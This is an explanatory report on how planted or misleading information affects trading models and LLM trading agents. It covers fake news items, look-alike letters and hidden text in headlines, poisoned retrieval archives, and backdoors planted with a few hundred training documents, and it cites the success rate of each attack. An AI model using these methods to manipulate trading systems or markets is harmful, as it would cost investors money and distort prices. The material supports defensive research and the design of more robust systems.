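# Can planted or misleading information fool trading algorithms, and does more data protect them?

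## How trading models take in information, and how false information reaches them

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide on or carry out trades in shares, currencies and other financial assets. Early programs followed fixed instructions about price and timing. Many later ones also take in text, such as newswire stories, company announcements and social media posts. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found in research from 2024 that firms increasingly use AI in algorithmic trading, investment research and sentiment analysis (automatically rating text as good or bad news).

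Anyone who can get text into such a program's input has some chance of changing what it buys and sells. In 2000, before such programs existed, a fake press release cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) replayed the case to three current language models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, and all three sold their whole position.

A trading model here is any program that turns data into buy, sell or hold decisions, with or without a person's approval. Its feed is the stream of news, posts or market data it reads, and an item is one headline, post, article or data point in that feed. Planted information is false or misleading input that someone puts where a trading model will read it, in order to change its trades.

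### The main kinds of trading model

The simplest trading models apply rules to prices, such as buying when the price rises above its recent average and selling when it has dropped by a set amount. These models don't process text, so a fake headline can reach them only after other traders have acted on it and moved the price.

Statistical forecasting models estimate the next price from past ones. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, used a neural network that forecasts the next day's price from 50 days of prices and trading volumes. It, too, takes no news as input.

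News-scoring systems turn text into numbers that other programs can trade on. RavenPack, a commercial service, processes every article on the Dow Jones Newswire and sends its subscribers two main kinds of score, both from 0 to 100. One rates how relevant the article is to a given company, and the other rates how good or bad the news is, with 50 as neutral. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) reports that the scores arrive about 300 milliseconds after the article and that RavenPack advises subscribers to ignore anything with a relevance below 90. An article about a merger gets a relevance score of about 20 for a bank that only advised on the deal.

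An LLM trading agent is a large language model that reads text and market data and issues trades itself. For their experiments in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built one with 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an older low-cost model from OpenAI. The agent receives the day's prices, technical indicators, its current position and a block of news. It returns an action, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Other agents are more elaborate. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) distinguish adaptive agents, which choose which tools to call and when, from procedural agents, which run through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

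In practice people combine these types. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading system in which fixed price rules monitor the positions, a language model proposes changes, and the operator can set each rule to notify, wait for approval or execute automatically within risk limits. Retail products leave more to the agent. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported that Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers link an outside agent to a separate account, where the agent can trade on its own and the customer is notified of each trade. By September 2026 Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts and was offering its own agents to millions of users, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

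### One headline, from feed to order

Rizvani and colleagues published enough of their trading system's design to trace a headline through it. The system trades ten large US stocks and makes at most one decision per stock per day. The example here is a real headline they cite, which reported a 13% jump in Nvidia's shares.

The headline comes from Refinitiv, a commercial news vendor, though a trader could also scrape it from a public website. In the team's survey, 16 of 27 finance practitioners said that data providers prepare the news for trading models, so an error can enter before the text reaches the trading firm. A language model then matches the headline to a company, which is harder than it looks. Refinitiv also returned this headline in a search for Microsoft, because the article mentioned a 1% fall in Microsoft's shares. If the headline had been matched to Microsoft, it would have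 counted as good news for a company whose shares had just dropped.

Next, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives the headline a sentiment score from -1 (bad for the stock) to +1 (good). The system averages the scores of all the day's headlines about Nvidia, then averages the last seven daily means to get a smoothed score. On a day with nine headlines, each has a weight of 1/9 in the daily mean and 1/63 in the smoothed score.

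The smoothed score then meets the price forecast in a weighted sum:

Σ = w_p · Δ + w_n · s̄

Here Δ is the forecast change in price as a fraction of today's price, s̄ is the smoothed sentiment score, and the weights w_p and w_n add up to 1. If Σ exceeds a threshold τ, the system buys. If Σ falls below -τ, it sells short, betting that the price will drop. Otherwise it holds cash. It places the order when the market next opens.

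Because of the threshold, a false item that shifts Σ slightly changes the trade only if Σ is already close to τ. The effect also depends heavily on how the designer sets w_n, because a forecast rise of 2% enters the sum as 0.02, whereas a week of very positive headlines can push s̄ towards 1. Designers have a good reason to give the news some weight, since in a 14-month test the system earned 7.9% on price forecasts alone and 19.22% with the headlines added.

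An LLM trading agent combines most of these steps into one. The model takes in the headline, the indicators and the account balance together and outputs a decision. The program has no separate sentiment score for the headline or weight for the news, and nobody can calculate in advance how much one item will count.

### Inputs that mislead

An invented report describes an event that never happened. Examples are the Emulex press release and the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, which hackers sent from the Associated Press account. Other kinds of information can be invented too. The planted items that Wang and Saxena tested on LLM agents include made-up readings of technical indicators and made-up agreement, where a single author attributes one conclusion to several sources.

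Old news, even if accurate, causes trouble when a model treats it as new, because the price may already reflect it. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of automated investing, lists stale data, malicious files and prompt injection as hazards when a system retrieves outside content. Prompt injection is text meant to give a language model new instructions. Planted information can work without new instructions, because the agent is already instructed to act on news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, attempts to override the instructions changed 14% of decisions, while misleading information changed 62%.

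A report can also be true but slanted. A company might announce record sales and leave out its shrinking margins, or a post might cite the two indicators that point up and omit the five that point down. Fact-checking would find no false statement in either. Machines are not always easier to fool this way than people. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020), the journal version of the RavenPack study, credits news-scoring systems with a particular ability to see through the positive spin in press releases.

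Text can be altered in ways that affect a program but that a person doesn't see. Rizvani and colleagues tested two such changes on news headlines. The first swapped letters in a company's name for look-alikes from another alphabet. The sentiment scores barely moved, but the program failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 headlines to the company, so they silently dropped out of the calculation. The second added words that a web browser hides from readers, and it reversed the sign of the sentiment score for 65.6% of headlines. Having a person check the news would not protect a firm from either change if that person sees only the displayed page.

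False information can also reach trading models in two ways that don't involve the news. Deceptive orders, which traders place without intending to complete them, give models that read the market's order book a false picture of supply and demand. Corrupted training data affects a model while the developer is still building it, so the data feed may contain nothing suspicious on the day of the trade.

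False information can reach trading models without an attacker. RavenPack's early software sometimes labelled an article as highly relevant to a company when it was not. Von Beschwitz and colleagues identified these mistakes by comparing the scores sent out at the time with those that a later, better version gave the same articles. Share prices moved in response to the mistaken scores and corrected after about 30 seconds. A mislabelled article can therefore have the same immediate effect as a planted one. But accidental errors affect different companies in different directions, so they partly cancel out, whereas someone who plants information chooses the company, the direction and the timing. A model's good record with accidental errors is therefore not evidence that it can cope with planted information.

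### The claim that more data protects

There is a serious argument that false information should have little effect on a model with plenty of data. A model that reads thousands of items a day can give each a tiny weight, so one false item should barely affect it. Its sources make their mistakes independently, so other sources soon confirm a true report but not a false one. The model also reads prices and filings, and a real collapse at a company shows up there as well as in text. Its training data included years of reports, some that moved prices and some that did not. If the model still makes a mistake, traders who use other sources take the opposite side of its trades and push the price back.

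That argument uses the word "scale" for five separate quantities, and any of them can grow while the rest stand still:

- The number of items. A false post that a thousand accounts repeat adds a thousand items to the feed. Genuine items shrink the influence of a false one, an effect known as dilution, provided that the model does something like averaging.
- The number of independent sources, meaning sources whose errors do not come from a common origin. The thousand reposts count as one source. Independent sources make corroboration possible: the model can wait for one of them to agree before it acts. It still has to do so, and in 15 published designs for LLM trading systems Wang and Saxena found none that both traces where an item came from and checks it against other outlets.
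- The number of kinds of data. A model that reads 50 newswires has one kind, and a model that reads one newswire, share prices and company filings has three.
- The number of training examples. These shape how a model interprets an item, but they contain no facts about what happened this morning.
- The number of traders who differ from one another. This is a property of the market and no single model can supply it. Wang and Saxena warn that builders copy a few published designs with the same models and news feeds, in which case a thousand agents may react as one.

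### Attack success, lost return and price distortion

Researchers measure the harm from planted information with three yardsticks, and much confusion comes from reading one as if it were another.

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the planted input achieves the study's stated effect. Wang and Saxena count any change in the agent's action or in the number of shares, compared with its decision on the same day without the planted text. In their main test, they ran each combination of planted text and stock ten times. They also reran the agent 150 times with nothing planted, and its decision never changed, which rules out random variation. When the agent already owned the stock, its normal decision was to sell, so bad news could not change that decision and the success rate was 0%. That rate is therefore little evidence of whether the agent treated the news as true.

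Lost return is the gap, in percentage points, between what a trading model earns on clean data and what it earns under attack. It can be completely unrelated to the attack's success rate. The look-alike letters in the study by Rizvani and colleagues changed at least one trading decision in every trial, and the average loss was 3.67 points of return over the 14 months. The worst trial lost 17.7 points, but the best gained 4.58 because a wrong decision sometimes turned out well. Wang and Saxena also found that an attack could increase returns, on a smaller scale. In their study, a sustained campaign of false good news across six stocks in a rising market left the average account $1,309 richer on $10,000 of starting money. More than half of the total gain came from one stock.

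The measured harm from fake news also depends on the comparison. Yan and colleagues ran an adaptive agent on one month of past prices. It earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. Fake news therefore lowered its return by 6.33 percentage points compared with genuine news, and by 2.55 points compared with no news.

Price distortion is a price move caused by false information, and it is measured by how far the move later reverses. The 30-second corrections after RavenPack's mistakes are an example. The other two measures can't detect it because these experiments replay historical prices, which stay the same however much the fooled model buys. A model could be fooled by every planted item but trade too little to move the price. And if enough people believe a false report, the price moves and then recovers even if no trading model has read the report.

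## Volume: when more items dilute a false one

A trading model that averages sentiment scores gets some protection from having more items. How much depends on whether only the genuine items increase or the false ones increase with them.

Suppose that n genuine items have an average score of g, and someone adds k false items with a score of f. The new mean is

(n·g + k·f) / (n + k)

and it differs from g by

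k·(f − g) / (n + k)

If k stays the same while n grows, this difference shrinks towards zero. Once there are many genuine items, doubling their number roughly halves the effect of the false ones. But if false items make up a fixed share p of the feed, the difference is p·(f − g), which doesn't depend on the number of items, so a bigger feed gives no extra protection.

The table below shows the effect of adding one false item, scored -1, to genuine items that all score +0.5. The last column assumes the system averages the last seven daily means, as Rizvani and colleagues' system does.

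| Genuine items that day | Daily mean with the false item | Fall in daily mean | Fall in smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.25 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Now suppose an attacker replaces 10% of the genuine items with items at −1. The daily mean is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, whether the feed has ten items or ten thousand.

Which case applies depends on where the extra items come from. A fake press release is one item however many genuine stories appear that day, but a network of automated accounts can post more as the feed grows. A firm can also cause the fixed share itself by adding open social media to its feed, which lets in false posts along with genuine ones.

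A diluted item can still affect the trading decision. If the system gives equal weight to news and to its price forecast, a fall of only 0.02 in the smoothed score has the same effect as cutting the forecast return by two percentage points.

Ten headlines a day is also a lot for one company. Rizvani and colleagues used 6,012 headlines on ten companies over 420 days, or about 1.4 per company per day, so more than half of the company-days must have had two headlines or fewer. They chose these companies partly because the press covers them heavily, so the top row of the table is probably the realistic one for a small company.

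The effect of a false headline also depends on the order of averaging. The system gives each day the same weight in the smoothed score, however many headlines the day had, so an attacker who can choose the day would choose a quiet one. Suppose six days have ten genuine headlines each and the seventh has one, all scored +0.5. A false headline scored -1 on the seventh day lowers the smoothed score by 0.11. If the system pooled all 62 headlines and averaged them once, the score would fall by only 0.02.

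### The median, and what smoothing costs

The median is the middle value once the scores are in order. When one item at -1 joins ten at +0.5, the median stays at +0.5. When it joins only one item at +0.5, the median is -0.25, the same as the mean, so the median gives no extra protection on a day with almost no news.

Statisticians compare such measures by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data someone must control to push the result as far as they like. It is 1/n for the mean of n unrestricted numbers, because changing one value is enough, and about one half for the median.

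Sentiment scores cannot go below -1, which limits how far one item can lower a mean. The share of false items needed to turn a good score bad is therefore a more useful measure for a trading model. If genuine items score +0.5 and false ones -1, the mean turns negative once the false share passes one third, and the median once it passes one half. The gap between these thresholds is wider when the genuine news is only mildly good. Ten items at +0.1 and one at -1 have a mean of zero and a median of +0.1.

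Real scores are more spread out, so the median moves a little. On 1 August 2024 Rizvani and colleagues collected nine headlines about Nvidia, with scores from -0.29 to 0.91. Their mean was 0.50 and their median 0.83. A tenth headline with a score of -1 would have lowered the mean to 0.35 and the median to 0.77.

The median discounts a true scoop as much as a lone false report. If one journalist uncovers a fraud while ten other headlines cover a product launch, the fraud story barely moves the median. The median is also worse than the mean when most items are false. If 60% of items score -1 and the rest score +0.5, the mean is -0.4 and the median is -1.

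Smoothing over several days has a similar drawback. Suppose that a company's headlines have been scoring +0.5, its accounts turn out to be fraudulent, and every headline from then on scores -1. The seven-day score is 0.29 after the first day and 0.07 after the second, and it doesn't turn negative until the third. Share prices can react to such news within minutes, as they did to the fake Emulex release, so by then most of the loss has probably happened. The news score is supposed to give early warning, but the price forecast may respond before it does.

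Smoothing spreads a false item's effect over a week rather than removing it. A false headline that lowers one daily mean by 0.14 lowers the smoothed score by 0.02 on each of seven days, which adds up to the same total. If the combined signal is near the trading threshold during that week, the system has seven chances to make a wrong trade.

### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues measured how altered news affects a whole trading system's returns. They assumed an attacker who knows one of the system's ten stocks and can change the headlines about it on a single day, but cannot change prices, the articles under the headlines, or any other day's news. They tried the attack on each stock on each day, once with look-alike letters and once with hidden text, for a total of about 8,000 trials. Each trial replayed 14 months of trading with $1 million of starting capital, and the team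 compared the final return with the 19.22% that the system earned on clean news.

Hidden text lowered the return by 3.18 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 3.67 points for look-alike letters, and it reduced the return in 77.3% of trials. The largest drop, 17.7 points, came from an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Both methods caused this drop, which left the system with a return of about 1.5%.

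One bad day can cost that much because a wrong trade changes how much money the system has for every later trade in the period. It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the false news and how much from the luck of later trades. The look-alike attack that raised the return the most fell one day after the worst case, so the averages are a better guide than the 17.7.

The attacker altered every headline about the stock that day, so no genuine ones were left to dilute the attack. These results therefore don't show that one false headline can defeat a large number of genuine ones. Hidden text in all nine Nvidia headlines lowered the daily mean by about 1.4, from 0.50 to -0.89. Hidden text in only one of them would have lowered it by at most 0.2. The look-alike letters left the system with no usable Nvidia headline, and would have done the same if there had been nine hundred. The only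 dilution came from the other six days in the smoothed score.

Rizvani and colleagues write that they split their results by stock and by news volume, but they published no table for news volume. Such a table could show whether attacks on busy days did less harm, but it would not test dilution directly, because every headline was false on both busy and quiet days. A direct test would alter one headline and vary the number of genuine ones around it.

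The paper's abstract also calls the 17.7 points a reduction in annual returns, but the tables give cumulative returns over 14 months. In yearly terms, the worst case is a drop from about 16.3% to 1.3%, or 15 points.

The team then replaced FinBERT with nine other language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The results for the look-alike letters varied a great deal:

| Model | Return on clean news | Days on which the attack had an effect | Average change in return, in points | Largest loss, in points |
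|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 79.7% | 3.9 | 16.0 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 100% | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| o3 | 16.8% | 8.3% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 44.5% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 79.2% | 3.8 | 15.0 |

The average change counts both gains and losses, so FinBERT's figure here is higher than its average loss of 3.67. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, did best because it often recognised the foreign letters and read the name correctly. FinBERT and FinLLaMA, another model for financial text, earned the most on clean news but were among the easiest to fool. In a period without an attack, a firm that chose o3 over FinBERT would have given up 2.4 points of return, which is less than a single attack on FinBERT cost on average.

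The ranking of the models is safer to rely on than the exact figures. For nine of the ten models, the share of affected days equals, to one decimal place, the drop in the model's accuracy at matching headlines to companies. Such close agreement would be surprising if days and headlines were measured separately.

All ten models received the same news, but the harm varied about ninefold because some models handled a particular kind of tampering better than others. More headlines would not have given the weaker models that ability.

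### Many articles in the archive, few in front of the model

Many systems built on large language models search an archive, keep the few articles that best match the question and ignore the rest. This step, called retrieval, can undo the benefit of volume. If an archive holds a million articles and the model reads ten, a false article among those ten is a tenth of what the model reads, and the 999,990 articles left out don't dilute it.

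Researchers first showed this for factual questions. An attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) extended the idea to forecasts, using 500 yes-or-no questions, mostly from prediction markets, and an archive of 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers.

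The basic system wrote several search queries for each question and fetched the 20 closest articles from the previous 60 days. A language model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system kept up to ten that scored at least 4. It then produced five forecasts from summaries of those articles and reported the median. A language model had written the planted articles to support one answer, and they competed with the genuine ones at every step.

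Lu and Zhang took forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the one the attacker wanted, and counted how often planted articles moved them across. One article did so in 56% of cases, three in 70%, five in 74% and ten in 89%. When the system was run again with nothing planted, 12% crossed. In a stricter comparison, adding five relevant but balanced articles moved 30% of forecasts upwards. So a sizeable part of the effect comes from adding any article on the topic, and the rest comes from the slant.

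The size of the archive gave little protection because the planted articles were written for particular questions, so they matched more closely than articles by journalists who had never seen the questions. The search found 84% of the planted articles, and their average relevance rating was 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

Stricter selection, intended to improve quality, made this worse. A second version of the system kept at most five articles and required a relevance score of at least 5. It forecast better on clean news, but with five planted articles the attack succeeded 77% of the time instead of 74%. The stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were planted, compared with 4.1 of ten in the looser version, so p rose from 41% to 74%.

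Lu and Zhang used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that overreacted to news of any kind. The models' average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Newer models would probably do better.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about stocks, such as what a company's stock would return over the next five days. They measured separately how often a system finds a false article and what it does after reading one.

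The newer models did no better on the reading side. Zhang and Stadie put one invented article at the top of the five passages that the model read. For three of the models combined, this reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, compared with 17% when the forecast was repeated with nothing planted. An invented article changed 64% of decisions and a genuine one in the same position changed 22%, so the effect was not just a response to fresh news.

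Volume did protect the search step in systems that made one forecast from five passages. Four of the five search methods picked up the false article in only 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combined matching by keyword and by meaning, picked it up in 15%. The archives held only about 3,000 passages each, but that was usually enough for five genuine ones to outrank the false one.

This protection largely disappeared in systems that search more thoroughly. Zhang and Stadie used published descriptions to rebuild two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater and one from xAI. Each runs eight or ten agents that make their own searches, which increases the chance that one will find the false article. At least one agent found it in 88% of the AIA system's runs and 90% of xAI's.

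Reading more passages restored some dilution. Each AIA agent read about 22 passages, and the false article changed 39% of the agents' decisions, compared with 60% for a model that read five. Averaging the ten agents lowered this only to 34%, because in this test all ten had read the same false article. The benefit also depended on the model, which need not give every passage equal weight. Running on xAI's Grok 4.20, the AIA system reversed 96% of opposing forecasts, almost the same as the 97% for a single call to Grok.

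When the systems had to find the article themselves, the AIA system reversed 33% of opposing forecasts and xAI's system reversed 41%. Both rates are much lower than 82% and more realistic for an attacker who can only publish and wait. The single-search system also reversed 33%, but most of that was random variation.

Adding similar versions of the false article had little effect. The single-search system's chance of finding at least one rose from 21% with one version to 28% with eight, because the versions competed for the same search. Using four articles that reported the invented event from different angles raised the chance from 25% to 59%, because together they could match a wider range of searches.

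Designers can still use a median if they make separate forecasts from different pieces of evidence. Lu and Zhang's system made one forecast per article and took the median. With one planted article, 18% of forecasts crossed the line, which was close to random variation. With five, 52% did, because planted articles then produced five of the roughly seven forecasts behind each median. Zhang and Stadie split their archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each and took the median. One false article could then influence at most one of the eight forecasts, and reversals fell from 82% to 14%. With four false articles written from different angles, reversals rose to 38%. The breakdown point of one half applies to the articles that reach the model, so an attacker needs a majority of those, not of the millions in the archive.

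This defence has the cost that the arithmetic predicts. It reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third.

A firm may not notice an attack by checking its model's average accuracy. Zhang and Stadie found that this hardly changed, from 48% on clean news to 52% under attack. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the invented article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. These changes largely cancelled out because the articles pointed the right way about half the time. An attacker who plans to trade against the model needs only to know which direction it will predict.

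Neither study placed trades, so neither shows how much money a trading model would lose. Both gave the attacker the exact question in advance. That is a strong assumption for an obscure political forecast but more plausible for trading, because anyone can guess that models are being used to predict whether Nvidia will go up this week.

### Poisoned training data

The difference between the number of false items and their share of the data also matters earlier, when a developer trains the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally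 more data, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to models' training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

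The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset their larger datasets and help explain why the clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The trigger probably matters too, because ordinary documents don't contain it and so give the model no examples of how it should respond to it. A false headline scored -1, by contrast, competes with genuine headlines about the same company.

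Damage without a trigger behaves more like an average. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

with C and a positive. On this formula, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less harm as the clean data grow, because ε falls. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so nobody can use the formula to predict the damage to a model that hasn't been tested. But it fits with Souly's result: more clean data helps against general corruption, and may not help against a narrow behaviour with its own trigger.

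Developers of trading models should therefore not treat a large training set as protection against backdoors. The most relevant example, cited by Souly and colleagues, is an earlier attack by Wan and colleagues on a language model called T5. About 100 poisoned examples in fine-tuning were enough to make the model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. In a news-scoring system, the chosen phrase could be a company's name.

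None of the models Souly and colleagues tested made trades, so their result does not show that 250 documents could make a trading model buy a particular stock. They tested simple behaviours, and they say that more complex ones may need more data. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoors they followed. A neural network that forecasts prices from past prices and volumes learns from a different kind of data, so their experiments give little indication of how many false prices it would take to corrupt one.

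There is also no way to convert 250 training documents into a number of false headlines. A headline in the feed affects the score for a week and then drops out of the average, but a backdoor stays in the model until further training gradually removes it or someone finds it.

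## One striking claim: when a language model does not average

More data dilutes a planted item when a trading model scores each item and averages the scores. An LLM trading agent does not average scores this way, so an item's influence depends on its content and on the rest of the input.

People read news in much the same way. Suppose an investor sees 50 routine headlines about a company and one report that police have arrested its chief executive. The investor won't average 51 scores, because the arrest, if it happened, matters more than all the rest. The press would have published the routine headlines whether or not the arrest happened, so even a thousand of them wouldn't change the odds that it did. A denial from the company would lower the odds, because a denial is more likely if the report is false.

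A model can therefore reasonably ignore the volume of other news. But if it accepts a striking report on too little evidence, no amount of routine news will outweigh that report.

### False news compared with false instructions

Wang and Saxena measured how often planted text changes an agent's trade. They ran their GPT-4o-mini agent on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and SanDisk, and collected about 10,000 decisions across all their experiments. In the main test, the agent owned no shares and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. They wrote 25 misleading texts, five for each of five techniques, and tested each text ten times on every stock. For comparison, they did the same with 20 texts that tried to override the agent's instructions.

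Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Invented agreement among several sources | 62% |
| A few facts that all point one way | 53% |
| Claims about the market's mood | 51% |
| All misleading information | 62% |
| All attempts to override instructions | 14% |

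The 14% figure slightly understates the danger from planted instructions, because a quarter of those texts tried to misuse tools this agent didn't have. Excluding those texts, the figure is 16%.

The 150 reruns with nothing planted rule out random variation, but Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the reruns don't show what adding any block of text would do. The planted instructions provide partial evidence, since the team also added them to the agent's input and they usually changed nothing.

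Two of the 25 texts changed the decision every time on every stock. One reported the arrest of the chief executive, and the other reported that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Repeated runs on the same stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once, which gives 15 successes out of 15 and a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%. That interval doesn't account for picking the two best performers out of 25. All the decisions in the main test were for the same trading day, so the result might differ in another market.

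In another 990 runs, the team tested 22 kinds of invented event. Success rates ranged from 87% for a rumour about export controls to 22% for a company missing its earnings target. When the agent changed its decision, it moved in the direction the attacker intended 87% of the time. Vague stories about market sentiment changed only 26% of decisions, and the direction of those changes was close to chance.

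False news items that named a company the agent wasn't trading changed only 7% of its decisions. So the agent mostly filtered out irrelevant news, but it had no comparable check on whether relevant news was true.

### Adding up to 240 headlines

Wang and Saxena also tested whether more headlines would dilute a false one. For Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia, they put one false item in a feed with 12, 60, 120 or 240 extra headlines and ran each combination five times. In all 60 runs, the false item changed the agent's decision from the one it made on the same enlarged feed without that item. In a system that averages scores, adding one item scored -1 to 240 scored +0.5 would lower the mean by only 0.006.

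The test is narrower than a ratio of 240 to 1 suggests. The team produced the extra headlines by repeating a pool of 12, so the largest feed contained each one about 20 times. These headlines were general market commentary. None contradicted the false item, and together they gave almost no evidence about whether it was true. In most of the study's experiments, the team also placed the false item after the other news, under its own label. If they did so here, the item was easier to pick out than if it had been mixed in with the other 240.

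The result therefore shows that a large amount of unrelated news didn't protect this agent on these three stocks. Wang and Saxena leave to future work what they call the stronger test, in which genuine reports contradict the claim.

In their stock forecasts, Zhang and Stadie came closer to testing contradiction. For 41 questions, they gave the model three genuine passages and two invented articles, one suggesting the stock would rise and the other that it would fall. A model that averaged the two would have forecast a return near zero, which would usually lead a trader to do nothing.

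Only 31% of the forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when the model read only genuine news. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large as without the two articles. The model had followed one article over the other, and its forecast agreed with the attacker's main article 44% of the time, down from 86% when that article appeared without the opposing one. The model's written explanation mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations expressed doubt about the direction.

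Some cancelling did occur when the AIA Forecaster averaged its ten agents. There the opposing article reduced the share of forecasts on the attacker's side from 79% to 53%. It also shrank 13% of forecasts to less than half their normal size, compared with only 0.3% for a single model.

Adding more false articles had as little effect as adding more genuine ones. Zhang and Stadie tested 83 questions on which the model had confidently forecast the opposite of what the attacker wanted. One invented article reversed 76% of those forecasts, and three invented articles about the same event also reversed 76%.

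Neither study tested a denial. Zhang and Stadie's opposing article did not dispute the facts but drew a different conclusion from them. Putting a genuine article beside the false one, as they also did, made no difference, but a genuine article could hardly refute an event that the researchers had made up.

### Signs of credibility

To find out why the successful items worked, Wang and Saxena next took five planted texts and changed one feature of the wording at a time, such as the named source, urgency, certainty or length. The report of the chief executive's arrest had changed every decision, but removing either its source or its signs of urgency stopped it from changing any. Presenting the report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference.

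The drop from 100% to 0% comes from only one invented event and one stock. The team tried each of the five texts on a single stock, with five runs per version and 175 runs in total. Five runs also give little more evidence than one when an agent nearly always does the same thing. The experiment shows that wording can decide the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Wang and Saxena describe the claim as unchanged in these versions. The report of an arrest is unchanged, but some of the deleted words carried information. They included a mention that the exchange had halted trading, which a reader could take as supporting evidence, and the time of the arrest. Without the time, the report could be old news that the share price already reflects. An agent that ignores an undated report with no source may be acting sensibly.

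Lu and Zhang found that the publisher's name made no difference to their forecasting models. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent, unlike a forecasting model, gives weight to the source. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the contrast may have nothing to do with trading.

Genuine breaking news also has signs of credibility, so a designer can't simply strip them out. Wang and Saxena argue against relying on text filters for this reason.

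### The trade the agent had planned

Without planted text, the agent planned to hold in ten of the 15 stocks and to buy in the other five. Misleading information changed 68% of the planned holds and 48% of the planned purchases. The gap was much wider for some techniques:

| Planted text | Planned holds changed | Planned purchases changed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented technical indicators | 91% | 12% |
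| One invented event | 69% | 100% |

Wang and Saxena attribute the 12% to fake indicators being unable to contradict a purchase that the real indicators already support. But they wrote the fake indicators to look like good news, so an agent that was about to buy and believed all of them would still buy, and the study would count that as a failed attack. The arrest and the resignation were bad news, so they could lead an agent to cancel a purchase.

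The tests with 22 invented events follow the same pattern. A false report of good earnings changed 71% of decisions, but a false report of bad earnings changed only 22%. Most of the agents had been planning to do nothing, so good news gave them a reason to buy, while bad news about a stock they didn't own often didn't call for any action.

Some changed decisions may not have led to a trade. The agent's instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, and in the main test the agent had no position to close. A switch from holding to selling still counted as a success.

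Comparing holds with purchases also means comparing different companies. The agent planned to buy stock in two energy companies and three makers of memory chips, data storage or optical parts. Results can vary widely between companies even when the plan is the same. The agent planned to hold both Amazon and Microsoft, but misleading information changed 87% of its decisions on Amazon and 34% on Microsoft.

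On five stocks, stricter trading instructions stopped false news from starting trades but not from cancelling them. False items changed 70% of decisions when the instructions told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to trade only with high confidence. The cautious agent never abandoned a planned hold, but it changed 70% of its planned purchases.

Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks to measure how the changed decisions affected profits. Each account had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single planted item made little difference: the average account gained $30 from false good news and $125 from false bad news. Repeating the bad news throughout the period cost an average of $309. The attacker had much more control over the trades than over the profits. Each item of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock,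 or 80% of what it could spend.

### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena built their agent on a cheap, fast model because they expect retail traders to use one. They then tried five of their strongest texts on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs for each combination.

| Model | Invented event | Market's mood | Invented indicators | Invented agreement | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
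| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

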